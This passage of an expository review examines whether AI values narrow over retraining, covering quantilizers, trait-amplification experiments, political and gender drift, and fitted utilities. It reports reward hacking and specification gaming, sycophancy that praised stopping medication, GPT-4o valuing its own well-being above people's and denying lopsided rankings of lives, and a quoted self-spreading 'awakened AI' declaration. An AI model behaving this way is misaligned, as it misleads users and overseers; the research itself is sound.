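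High average agreement with people doesn't rule out extreme outcomes either. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. It values three of the settings exactly as people do, but mistakenly rates the fourth, in which two trains collide, as the best. Because it chooses the highest-rated setting, it causes the collision. They also prove that in a continuous world, however closely an AI's values are required to match people's on average, some disastrous objective meets the requirement. But the objective in their proof is artificial, with a narrow spike of value at the worst possible state, and they expect natural objectives that pass a strict test to be mostly well aligned. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a disastrous objective.

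### Freezing, updating and stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to avoid the loss. One is to make the AI leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If flood spending stays at 3 million, any improvement in the AI's score is a real improvement for the town. Doing this is hard in practice, because the AI would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

People can also update the AI's objective as the world changes. At each step, they include the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of cost. When the three amounts are 2, 2 and 6 million, those attributes are roads and schools. Once all three amounts reach 3.33 million, shifting resources between them no longer helps, and people should stop the AI. This works only if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. If it might waste resources, the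 only safe choice in the worst case is to turn it off at once.

Combining the two methods leads to the best state. The AI repeatedly gives up some of the attribute with the lowest benefit per unit of cost to get more of the one with the highest, and leaves the rest unchanged. Starting from 5, 4 and 1, it would first even out roads and flood defences to reach 3, 4 and 3, and further trades would bring it closer to an even split.

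Neth objects that updating the objective requires people to measure every attribute and its importance, when they used an incomplete objective because these were hard to measure. Stopping the AI whenever things seem to be getting worse is less demanding, since people need to know only the direction of change. But harm can be delayed. A town that stops maintaining its flood defences may notice no harm for twenty years. Tail loss creates another problem if developers use a second model to check the AI's work, because a checker trained on the same data may also have lost information about flood defences.

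### Agents that choose among typical actions

An AI can also maintain flood defences without valuing them, by copying what towns usually do. Suppose that among 1,000 past budgets, one included nothing for flood defences and the others included between 2 and 4 million. An AI that copies one of these budgets at random will choose the one with nothing 0.1% of the time.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between imitation and optimization called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks typical actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top few per cent. Given 1,000 typical budgets, a 10% quantilizer whose objective omits flood defences picks from the 100 that spend most effectively on roads and schools. These include the budget with no flood defences, so the quantilizer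 chooses it 1% of the time, whereas a maximizer would choose it every time.

In general, if D(a) is the probability of an action in the typical distribution and q is the fraction from which the quantilizer picks, its probability of choosing the action is at most

D(a) / q.

A 10% quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most ten times that of typical behaviour. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the conditions for such guarantees. Typical actions must do little hidden harm on average, and there must be a limit to how much better an action can be than its score suggests. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

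Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned, so the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. A 1% quantilizer did much better than plain imitation on this task. On the other two, quantilizers did better than the maximizer but somewhat worse than imitation.

Quantilizers have other weaknesses. A 1% risk per budget becomes a 63% risk over 100 independent budgets, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), limiting optimisation in this way is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it makes the AI worse at everything. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

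Repeated training can also remove the protection. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes building a quantilizer by drawing several outputs from a generative model and keeping the best. A commenter suggested training the model on its own outputs so that its typical output improves over time. Suppose each generation learns only from the better half of its predecessor's budgets, as judged by a score that ignores flood defences. The share of budgets with no flood defences can then double each time, from 0.1% to 51% after nine generations and 100% after ten. Every generation stays within the quantilizer's limit, but that limit is relative to the previous model's behaviour, not to what human councils do.

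### Losing rare values and losing rare actions

Tail loss can remove rare actions as well as rare values. If a budget without flood defences is missing from one generation's sample, an AI that only copies or quantilizes that sample can't choose it, even if the AI doesn't value flood defences. Losing rare actions can therefore make such an AI more cautious.

The next table shows how much an AI that always picks the best available budget would spend on flood defences once that option is missing from the record.

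| | Chooses only from past budgets | Considers every possible budget |
|---|---|---|
| Values all three items | About 3.33 million | 3.33 million |
| Has forgotten flood defences | About 2 million | Nothing |

The danger arises when an AI has lost a rare value but can still find rare actions. In the lower left cell, the AI optimizes as hard as it can and no longer values flood defences, but the town keeps most of its protection because every available budget funds some flood defences.

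That protection works only if the rare action is unavailable, and a neural network seldom reduces a probability to exactly zero. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a common safeguard, which penalises an AI for straying from a model that imitates a trusted person. In unfamiliar situations, the imitator has too little data to rule out actions the person would never take, so it gives them some probability. An AI that stays close to the imitator may therefore still do things the person wouldn't. The paper suggests using an imitator that requests help when it is uncertain.

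Some actions that prevent harm, such as stopping a machine in an emergency or refusing an order, rarely appear in records of ordinary work. An AI that lost these actions would behave more typically but be less safe when something went wrong.

A model with moderate values could become dangerous if developers train it on text that has lost rare considerations and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at completing tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, including actions that appear in no human example. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases of AI systems that exploited whatever their environment allowed, such as agents that used a bug in a physics engine to "surf" on boxes.

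Reinforcement learning can bring back a lost action more easily than a lost value. If an AI's score counts roads and schools but not flood defences, the AI will discover by trying many budgets that cutting flood defences raises its score, because it leaves more money for roads and schools. The score won't reward it for discovering that flood defences matter.

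## Experiments that retrain models and track their opinions and traits

If a line of models only copies earlier text, its traits should persist or drift in no particular direction. If something in the process favours a trait, that trait should grow. Several teams have tested this by repeatedly retraining language models and measuring an opinion or trait after each round. Some traits faded and others grew. Political text became more neutral in one experiment and more right-leaning in another.

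### Copying an instilled trait

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits and tested whether training them on their own output would strengthen the trait. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) A model with the "bliss" trait writes in a mystical, effusive tone and tells a user who feels invisible that "the Spiral sees all". For "misalignment", the team used examples of reckless financial advice, such as telling someone to put a whole bonus into one start-up. The other traits were superstitious optimism (which the team called "lucky"), hopelessness, misanthropy, sycophancy and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

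The team instilled each trait by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples, sometimes fewer than 20. They then trained a new model on text from this "seed" model, and repeated the process with each new model. After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the new model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale of 1 to 100. The team called a trait amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

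In the first experiments, each new model simply imitated its predecessor. Chat models, including Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B, learned from their predecessors' answers to questions about work, health and other personal matters. Other models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, learned from free-form documents their predecessors wrote. Nearly all of these runs restarted from the original model each round, so a trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

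Most traits persisted or faded. When each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted for at least 20 rounds. Smaller samples gave erratic results. The lucky trait grew when the team used 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished by the sixth round. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs with documents. In Qwen3-32B, both bliss and misalignment grew when each round used 30 documents, but persisted or faded when each round used 50.

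Roe and colleagues also repeated the chat runs in which a trait had grown. With the same seed model and new random choices afterwards, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they retrained the seed model too, the trait grew in only one of 170. This last result probably exaggerates how fragile amplification is. Going from 14 to 16 examples raised hopelessness in the seed model from about 5% to 40% on the trait scale, so many of the retrained seed models hardly had the trait to begin with.

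Where a trait did grow through imitation, the model usually deteriorated as well. One lucky model ended up writing little except emoji associated with luck, such as four-leaf clovers, and a hopeless Llama model kept repeating "I'm sorry". These models get very high trait scores, but they have broken down, so their scores are little evidence of their values. Sycophancy was a more worrying exception, because the sycophantic models still wrote fluently, though in repetitive phrases, while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

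### Preferring the latest model's answers

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, a setup that represents users who always prefer the newest version.

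When each round started from the previous round's weights, bliss increased strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment barely at all. The lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs of answers per round. When each round started from the original model instead, traits mostly didn't grow. One aggressive configuration, with a large dataset and a learning rate that never decreased, produced some growth that stopped after the second round.

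| | Each round restarts from the original model | Each round continues from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates earlier text | Mostly persists or fades | No clear growth with documents; hopelessness sometimes grew in chat models |
| Prefers the latest model's answers | Mostly persists or fades | Often grows |

A simple calculation helps to explain the table. Let g be the latest model's lead over the original model on some trait. Suppose that a round of preference training moves a model k × g points towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones, where k depends on how intensive the training is. A model that continues from the latest weights already has the lead g, so it finishes the round with

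(1 + k) × g,

while a model that starts again from the original has no lead and finishes with k × g. If k is 0.5, a lead of 10 points grows to 15 and then 22.5 with continued weights, but shrinks to 5 and then 2.5 with restarts. Restarting could amplify the trait only if k were greater than 1, which fits the fact that only an aggressive configuration did so.

Imitation lacks this push because it has no rejected answers to move away from. A perfect copy of a model with a 10-point lead has the same lead. Continuing to train from the latest weights adds little, since the model already writes like its training data.

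DPO is a form of selection in this experiment, and the result fits the theory that repeated selection moves a model towards whatever the selector rewards. But the team built the selector's preference into the design, and no real users compared the answers. Real users would presumably tire at some point of a model that talked about destiny in every answer.

The runs with continued weights also show that a trait can become more extreme while the text becomes more varied. The team measured "branching factor", which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. It rose along with the lucky trait, and fell sharply only in the three runs where the text stopped making sense. A researcher who tracked only output entropy might therefore have missed that the models were becoming more superstitious. The text still degraded somewhat, as sentences became much shorter, but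 the judge continued to rate most of it as coherent.

### Political posts that became more neutral

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, studied opinions that were already in human text. They divided about 95,000 tweets that US senators posted in 2021 into left-wing and right-wing sets, then built five source datasets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% left-wing.

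Each chain lasted 20 generations. The first model learned from 8,000 human posts, and each later model learned from 4,000 posts drawn from a growing pool. Every generation added newly generated posts to the pool and, depending on the data mix, new human posts too. Every generation used a fresh base model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, picked at random from four families (Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon). Llama 3.3 70B rated the political lean of 250 generated posts from each generation on a scale from 0 (radical left-wing) to 100 (radical right-wing).

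The share of neutral posts rose, while the shares of extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing posts fell. The shares of moderately partisan posts stayed about the same, which suggests that neutral posts gradually replaced extreme ones. The share of non-political posts rose only marginally, so the models still wrote about politics almost as often as before.

How the average political lean changed depended on the source data. Chains that began with strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing data moved towards the centre. Those that began moderately left-wing moved further left, and those that began moderately right-wing crossed over to the left. When the team removed neutral posts from the calculation, the shift to the left was stronger. The chains may therefore have two tendencies, one towards neutrality and a weaker one towards the left.

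Mixing base models does not seem to explain the result. The pattern was similar in chains that used the same base model throughout, although Falcon moved somewhat further left and Llama moved somewhat less.

This is the clearest experimental case of political text becoming bland, but averaging is a poor description of it, because a chain that starts with only right-wing posts and becomes neutral is moving away from the typical position in its own source data. The result looks more like a return to the learner's prior, since every generation started from a base model that had already learned from a much wider range of text. The sampling method may also have contributed by removing rare wordings. It used a high temperature of 1.5 but discarded any token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one.

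"Neutral" can also mean two things here. A post that proposes a compromise on border policy takes a moderate position, while a post that announces a hearing on border policy takes none. A judge could reasonably score both at 50. The experiment therefore shows that partisan language became rarer, but not whether the models' posts came to favour compromise or stopped taking positions.

The study also offers some evidence on whether a change in one area of a model's behaviour spreads to others. Kovač and colleagues trained chains of models on a mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text, then tested which properties of the human data predicted later losses of quality and diversity. Of the 21 statistically significant relationships they found, only three linked the data from one source to losses in text generated for another. For example, the properties of the Reddit data seldom affected the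 generated Wikipedia paragraphs. The team did not test opinions, but if values behaved the same way, a change in how a model discusses politics on social media might leave its medical advice unchanged, which would make a single overarching value less likely.

### Political news that moved right

Wang found that retrained GPT-2 moved steadily to the right when it continued passages from US political news. Statistical simulations in the same paper show that a bias can intensify even without sampling error. In that case, a larger sample would slow the loss of rare text but would not stop the bias from growing.

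The team also looked for individual neurons whose activity tracked the bias or the collapse, and found largely different sets for the two. This suggests separate causes, but the evidence is correlational. The effect of the countermeasures against collapse is less certain because the reported result changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from October 2024, Wang reported that two of the three countermeasures, Preservation and Accumulation, limited both the bias and the collapse. In the published version, from December 2025, the team reported that the bias persisted even when collapse was under control. An independent replication would help settle how far keeping older data protects a model from political drift.

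Articles can move to the right on average without any individual article becoming more extreme. Suppose every article scores either 40 (mildly left-wing) or 60 (mildly right-wing). If the share of right-wing articles rises from 60% to 90%, the average rises from 52 to 58, but no article is further from the centre. The average can also move in one direction while strongly partisan text disappears, as happened when senators' posts from moderately left-wing sources moved further left.

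It is harder to explain why the two political results went in opposite directions. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the four base models in the other study are several years newer, so they learned from different text and may have had different leanings before the experiments began. The source texts also differed, since news articles and senators' posts cover politics differently. Nobody has run both kinds of model on both datasets to find out which difference matters.

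### Gender and occupation

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured an association instead of an opinion. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. In one version, the model kept roughly the first 30 words of each human biography and wrote the rest, so about half the text was synthetic. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The team used these new biographies for the next round of training and continued for five rounds.

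After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the person's actual profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. The team compared the model's accuracy for men and women in each profession, then combined the 28 differences into one figure by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large differences extra weight.

| Training text | Start of each round | Gap at the start | Highest gap | Gap after the last round | General knowledge after the last round |
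|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | Repeated training | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Half synthetic | Same starting model | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Half synthetic | Previous model | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Wholly synthetic | Same starting model | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Wholly synthetic | Previous model | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The gap between men and women widened in three of the four synthetic settings but stayed roughly level when the model was trained on human text, so synthetic text probably caused the increase. In the fourth synthetic setting, the gap grew for two rounds, then fell almost to its starting level. By then the model was also much worse at identifying professions, and a model that is inaccurate for everyone can have a small gap.

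The largest changes exaggerated familiar associations between gender and profession. When half the training text was synthetic and each round continued from the previous round's weights, the model initially recognised female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses. By the fifth round, the difference was 43 points. For attorneys, men's advantage grew from 21 to 49 points. Changes in other professions were less consistent. Women's advantage among interior designers rose from 30 to 49 points in the fourth round, then fell to 21 in the fifth. Attorneys, nurses and pastors account for 57% of the final squared gap, although the gap for pastors had hardly changed.

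Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The best support comes from the runs in which every round started from the same model. After the first round of training on half-synthetic data, the gap had risen to 17.5 while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 42%. The evidence is weaker for the runs in which each round continued from the previous round's weights. There, the biggest jump in the gap, from 15.9 to 20.4, came only after the MMLU score had fallen from 42% to 36%. Training on human-written biographies also lowered the MMLU score, so part of this decline comes from training repeatedly on one kind of text.

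Perplexity, the other sign of health the team cites, improved throughout, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 with half-synthetic text and continued weights. But they measured it on the same text the model had just learned from. Narrower text is easier to predict, so a falling figure could be a symptom of collapse. Two further tests of bias also gave conflicting results. One score doubled in the same setting, while the share of cases in which the model preferred a stereotypical sentence ended at 56%, down from 58%.

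### Why the results point in different directions

The studies started with different tendencies and measured different things.

| Study | Measure | Source of the tendency | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | Tone, advice and stated beliefs | A few examples chosen by the team | Persisted or faded; often grew with continued preference training |
| Kovač and colleagues | Political lean of posts | Senators' posts and the base models | More neutral, with a pull to the left |
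| Wang | Political lean of news text | News articles and GPT-2 | Further right |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Difference in accuracy between men and women | Human biographies and the base model | Wider gap |

Restarting from the original model weakens an instilled trait but brings back a bias that the model already had. Qwen3-4B scored only about 2 out of 100 for hopelessness before the team instilled it, so going back to that model in every round pulled the trait down. Qwen2.5-0.5B already had a gender gap of 10.3 before it was trained on any of the biographies, so going back to an earlier version of it restores the association. This may be why restarting usually prevented growth in the seven traits but only modestly reduced the growth of gender bias. Developers who retrain from a clean base model may therefore remove a recently acquired trait but keep a bias that was already in the base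 model.

Sample size explains some of the erratic results. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 answers typically varies by 9 percentage points through chance, compared with 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. A few samples in a row that happen to include too many answers with the trait can therefore look like amplification. Chance can't explain everything, because random changes would strengthen traits as often as weaken them, and in most of the small runs the traits faded.

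Selection seems to matter more than any other difference between the studies. Only the DPO experiments had a selector that consistently preferred one kind of answer, and only in those did traits grow over a wide range of settings. The other experiments trained on unfiltered output, so any steady change had to come from the model, the sampling method or the source data. In the experiment on language structure, a filter for useful text preserved more grammatical regularity, which also suggests that selection can outweigh the effects of plain copying.

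The results on politics and gender are also compatible, because sharpening can remove rare answers from every group and still widen the gap between groups whose majorities differ. A model could write fewer partisan posts and also become more likely to describe a nurse as a woman. Whether it counts as blander or more extreme depends on which of the two a researcher measures.

### Opinions, associations and goals

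The two political studies measured the political lean of text that a model wrote. The biography study measured associations between gender and occupation. A model that fails to recognise a male nurse might still reject the claim that men should avoid nursing. The seven traits differ in kind. Bliss is mostly a tone, misanthropy is a belief about people, and misalignment in this experiment is a tendency to give bad advice.

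None of these experiments measured whether a model persistently pursues a goal. They didn't give a model a task it could complete only by sacrificing something else, or check whether it would keep its view when a user objected. Roe and colleagues used 12 single questions for each trait, so every conversation ended after one reply. A high misalignment score means that a model recommends risky investments, not that it would try to make someone invest.

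One bliss model, Qwen3-8B, wrote a long declaration in the voice of an awakened AI, asking readers to share the text and promising that when another AI repeated its words, "the spiral grows". The model had learned from examples in that style and only wrote another one, so the declaration doesn't show that it wanted to spread its beliefs. To find out whether it had that goal, researchers would have to give it a way to spread the text and something to lose by doing so.

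The studies also did not test whether a model's answers become easier to predict from a few considerations in later generations, so they reveal little about whether values come to follow a short rule. The experiment on Nvidia comes close to this question, but it can't show whether a specific opinion broadens into a general attitude or simply disappears. The team assumed, perhaps rightly, that pessimism about one company's shares was too narrow to survive many rounds, so they used questions about matters such as buying a house or changing careers and had the judge look for general caution.

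None of the studies tracked a rare moral view, such as that of the 2% who condemn a life-saving lie. The closest equivalent is the extreme political posts, which became rarer. The researchers did not check whether these posts contained exceptions to a broader principle, or whether the models applied any principle more widely once there were fewer such posts.

### Distance from current models

These models are far smaller and simpler than the frontier models of 2026. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, appeared only in the chat experiments, and the political and gender studies retrained models with at most about 2 billion parameters. Each round used between a few dozen and tens of thousands of training examples, far less than the trillions of tokens in a large model's original training data. Roe and colleagues saw little change with ten or a hundred times more examples, but caution that this might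 not hold at the scale of training a whole new model.

These experiments probably differ from frontier development more in the type of training than in model size. Frontier developers combine imitation with preference training and reinforcement learning on long tasks, while these experiments tested imitation and preference training separately and omitted reinforcement learning on long tasks. Repeatedly updating a deployed model from user feedback would resemble the continued preference training in which traits grew. Training a new model on a web that contains the old model's writing would be closer to the document experiments, where growth was rare. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another, and mixing in a fixed set of curated examples between rounds. They have tested only the effect of restarting, on Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

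## Whether values have tightened across released models

Researchers can also look for narrowing values in commercial models, since each new release has probably learned from more machine-written text than the last. But developers change many other things between releases, so any narrowing may have other causes.

### A cloud of values for each model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) report in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that models' values have tightened over successive releases of GPT, Qwen and Llama. They call this "value crystallization", meaning only that a model's values concentrate around a stable point, not that the model persistently pursues a goal.

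The team asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, repeating each question with 625 background descriptions. These descriptions combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. The team converted the answers into scores for ten values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as power, tradition and stimulation (a taste for excitement and novelty). Each background gives one set of ten scores, so each model appears as a cloud of 625 points. The team plotted these clouds using UMAP, which reduces the ten dimensions to two. It keeps similar profiles close together but can distort distances and densities.

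A tight cloud means that a model's scores hardly change with the background. Each score is an average over the model's possible answers, so the answers themselves can still vary widely. If a model strongly endorses obedience half the time and rejects it half the time, whatever the background, its average stays the same and its cloud is tight. A model with a single goal can also have a wide cloud. For example, a model whose only goal is saving lives might recommend obedience during a flood and disobedience under a murderous government.

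### How much the clouds tightened

In the published maps, the clouds become denser from GPT-2 to GPT-5, from Qwen-7B to Qwen3-8B and from Llama-7B to Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues report the spread of some individual models on the flattened map, but they don't give a figure for each step. They also report how far each model's scores lie from the human average, measured on all ten values.

| Release | Spread of the cloud | Distance from the human average |
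|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |

These figures show no steady tightening, and GPT-5's cloud is about 50% wider than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The denser clouds in the GPT maps may therefore mostly reflect the step from GPT-2, which only continues text, to models trained to answer questions. Among the representative models, two of the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.453) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.480), have the widest clouds.

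The Qwen and Llama comparisons are fairer because they use base models of roughly the same size. But the paper also describes later Qwen clouds as lying "progressively farther" from people, which its own measurements don't support. For the Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the distance from people on the map was 5.4, 7.1, 4.1 and 5.6 over four successive generations.

The stronger finding is that models' values are unusual, which is the opposite of regression to the centre. The average person is 0.527 from the human average, and the GPT models in the table are about twice as far away. When the team compared models with national populations, about 92% of the squared gap came from a difference in the centre, not in the spread. They also sorted people into five types, and nine of the twelve closed models were closest to the rarest type, which makes up 10.5% of respondents.

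That rare type scores high on power, but power isn't among the top three values of any GPT model in the study. The GPT models' top value is always stimulation, though it's unclear what that score measures. Five language models decided which values each survey question reflects, and all five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. A model can therefore raise its stimulation score by saying that friends matter.

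### A pursued goal or steadier answers

This study never required a model to give anything up, so it can't show that a model pursues the values it scores highest on. One result suggests that models don't. In two small models, the team judged that a prompt alone could shift 12 of the 20 value scores by an amount comparable to the differences between countries. A model that drops a value when prompted to is unlikely to give up much for it.

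The comparison with people is also uneven, because a country's cloud has one point per person, while a model's has one point per background. About half of the representative models varied less than the most uniform country, but a single person who answered the survey 625 times might also vary little.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the tightening to preference training and to compression. A model can memorise only about 3.6 bits per parameter, so when its training data far exceeds that limit it has to discard particulars and keep general patterns. The compression explanation resembles the argument that losing exceptions leaves a simpler rule, but it doesn't depend on model-written data. It also works only if training data grows faster than models do, since a larger model has to discard less of the same data. The evidence for preference training is more direct, because instruction-tuned versions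 of Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had tighter clouds than the base versions from the same generation.

### Forced choices and fitted utilities

Choices between outcomes come closer to measuring what a model would give up. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked which outcome each model preferred and allowed only "A" or "B". They repeated most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

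They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap in utility equals the combined noise in the denominator, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time. If the gap is twice the noise, it does so 98% of the time. As with the softmax rule, more decisive answers may reflect either stronger preferences or less randomness.

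Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were more decisive and more consistent, including by producing fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. A single set of utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

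Values can be coherent in this sense and still be very complicated. A utility function would perfectly fit a randomly shuffled ranking of the 500 outcomes, but no short rule would predict that ranking or the memorised list of 1,000 verdicts. Evidence that values had become simpler would have to show that the utilities follow from a few considerations, such as lives saved or power gained. Mazeika and colleagues tested power and found that the models' utilities correlated moderately with how much non-coercive power an outcome would give an AI. That correlation showed no trend as capability increased, but more capable models were more averse to coercive power.

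The utilities of more capable models were also more similar to one another, which the team suggests is probably because the models learned from overlapping data. Less noise in the fitted utilities could also explain some of the increase. If two small models had identical values, but half of the variation in each one's fitted utilities were noise, their measured similarity would be only about 0.5. It would rise as the noise fell, even if neither model's values changed.

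### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely applicable part of the method is the exchange rate, because it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the utilities. For each good X, the team fitted the curve

U(N units of X) = a ln N + b,

then calculated how many units of one good have the same utility as a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, the team notes, the same model may deny ranking countries in this way.

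A lopsided exchange rate can come from a very weak preference. Suppose the combined noise is 1, saving ten lives instead of one raises utility by only 0.25, and one Japanese life has 0.25 more utility than one American life. The model would choose the Japanese life only 60% of the time, but the exchange rate would be ten to one. A rate of this size might therefore come from a strong bias between countries, or from a slight bias in a model whose choices depend little on how many lives are saved. The published rates also describe hypothetical outcomes and focus on GPT-4o, so they don't show whether trade-offs became more extreme from one release to the next.

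### Order, wording and the missing third option

The order of the options affects some answers. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the format requires a choice. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders also made the utilities fit better across many models.

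The car example is persuasive, but the better fit is weaker evidence that models choose "A" because they are indifferent. Averaging would also improve the fit if the habit were a simple, unrelated bias. A model that didn't understand a comparison might also choose "A" every time, and the method would record that as if the model had weighed the options and found them equal.

To test the effect of wording, the team translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated. But these checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and a high correlation over all 500 outcomes is easier to achieve than a stable exchange rate. An asteroid strike will rank below a free kayak under almost any wording, while a small shift in the utility of Japanese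 or American lives could change the exchange rate between them several-fold.

Forced choice is harder to defend for questions about whose life matters more. Many people would refuse to choose, and a model trained to treat everyone equally might do the same if it could. If it has to answer, any consistent way of breaking ties looks like a preference. Offering "neither" or "equally good" as a third option would show how much of the ranking remains when the model isn't forced to choose.

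### When users and models learn from each other

Values could also narrow because people change along with the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns opinions from its users, repeats them with authority and then learns again from the users it has influenced.

Their mathematical model has N − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 0.1 means counting someone's belief at a tenth of its stated confidence. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier opinions again when these come back to them. The group settles permanently on a wrong answer if

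(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4, so each round trip quadruples the existing confidence. New observations add confidence much more slowly and soon stop mattering. The team points out that people tend to give each voice less weight as the group grows, so a large population may not cross the threshold as easily as its size suggests. The final error comes from chance errors in the early observations, so, as with random copying, the group becomes certain without moving in any particular direction.

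Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 agents and an "authority" that could see all their views. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted the authority. On all four topics, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from one extreme stance to the other. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. Opinions on it started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended near 0.9, whereas averaging would have left them in the middle. Some agents also began to hedge, so a group can move to one side of a question while individual statements become milder. The simulations changed only the text in the prompts and did not retrain the model.

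### Users' messages after new GPT versions

For evidence from real use, the team analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches. Their main measure of diversity depends on how much of the tree lies between two randomly chosen concepts, and ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are unrelated. A score of 0.5 means that two typical concepts belong to the same cluster of about 2,300 concepts.

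The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a new version of a model. Other measures of diversity gave mixed results for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update. The team also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for identity, language and other factors. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

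These figures describe what users wrote, not what the models valued. They also concern topics, so two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate may contribute the same concept. People might write about fewer subjects because a new version is especially good at certain tasks. The feedback explanation also depends on each new version having learned from similar users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

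### Why these trends can't be credited to tail loss

Successive releases differ in size, training data, preference training and company policy, as well as in how much model-written text they learned from, and any of these differences could make values more uniform. Mazeika and colleagues show that fine-tuning alone can change a model's values. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 comparisons to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new comparisons rose from 73% to 91%. A company that revises its preference data between releases could produce a similar shift without any loss of rare text.

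The timing also counts against the tail-loss explanation. Almost none of the text on the web was machine-written before 2022, so training on it can hardly explain changes between GPT-2 and the first models trained to follow instructions.

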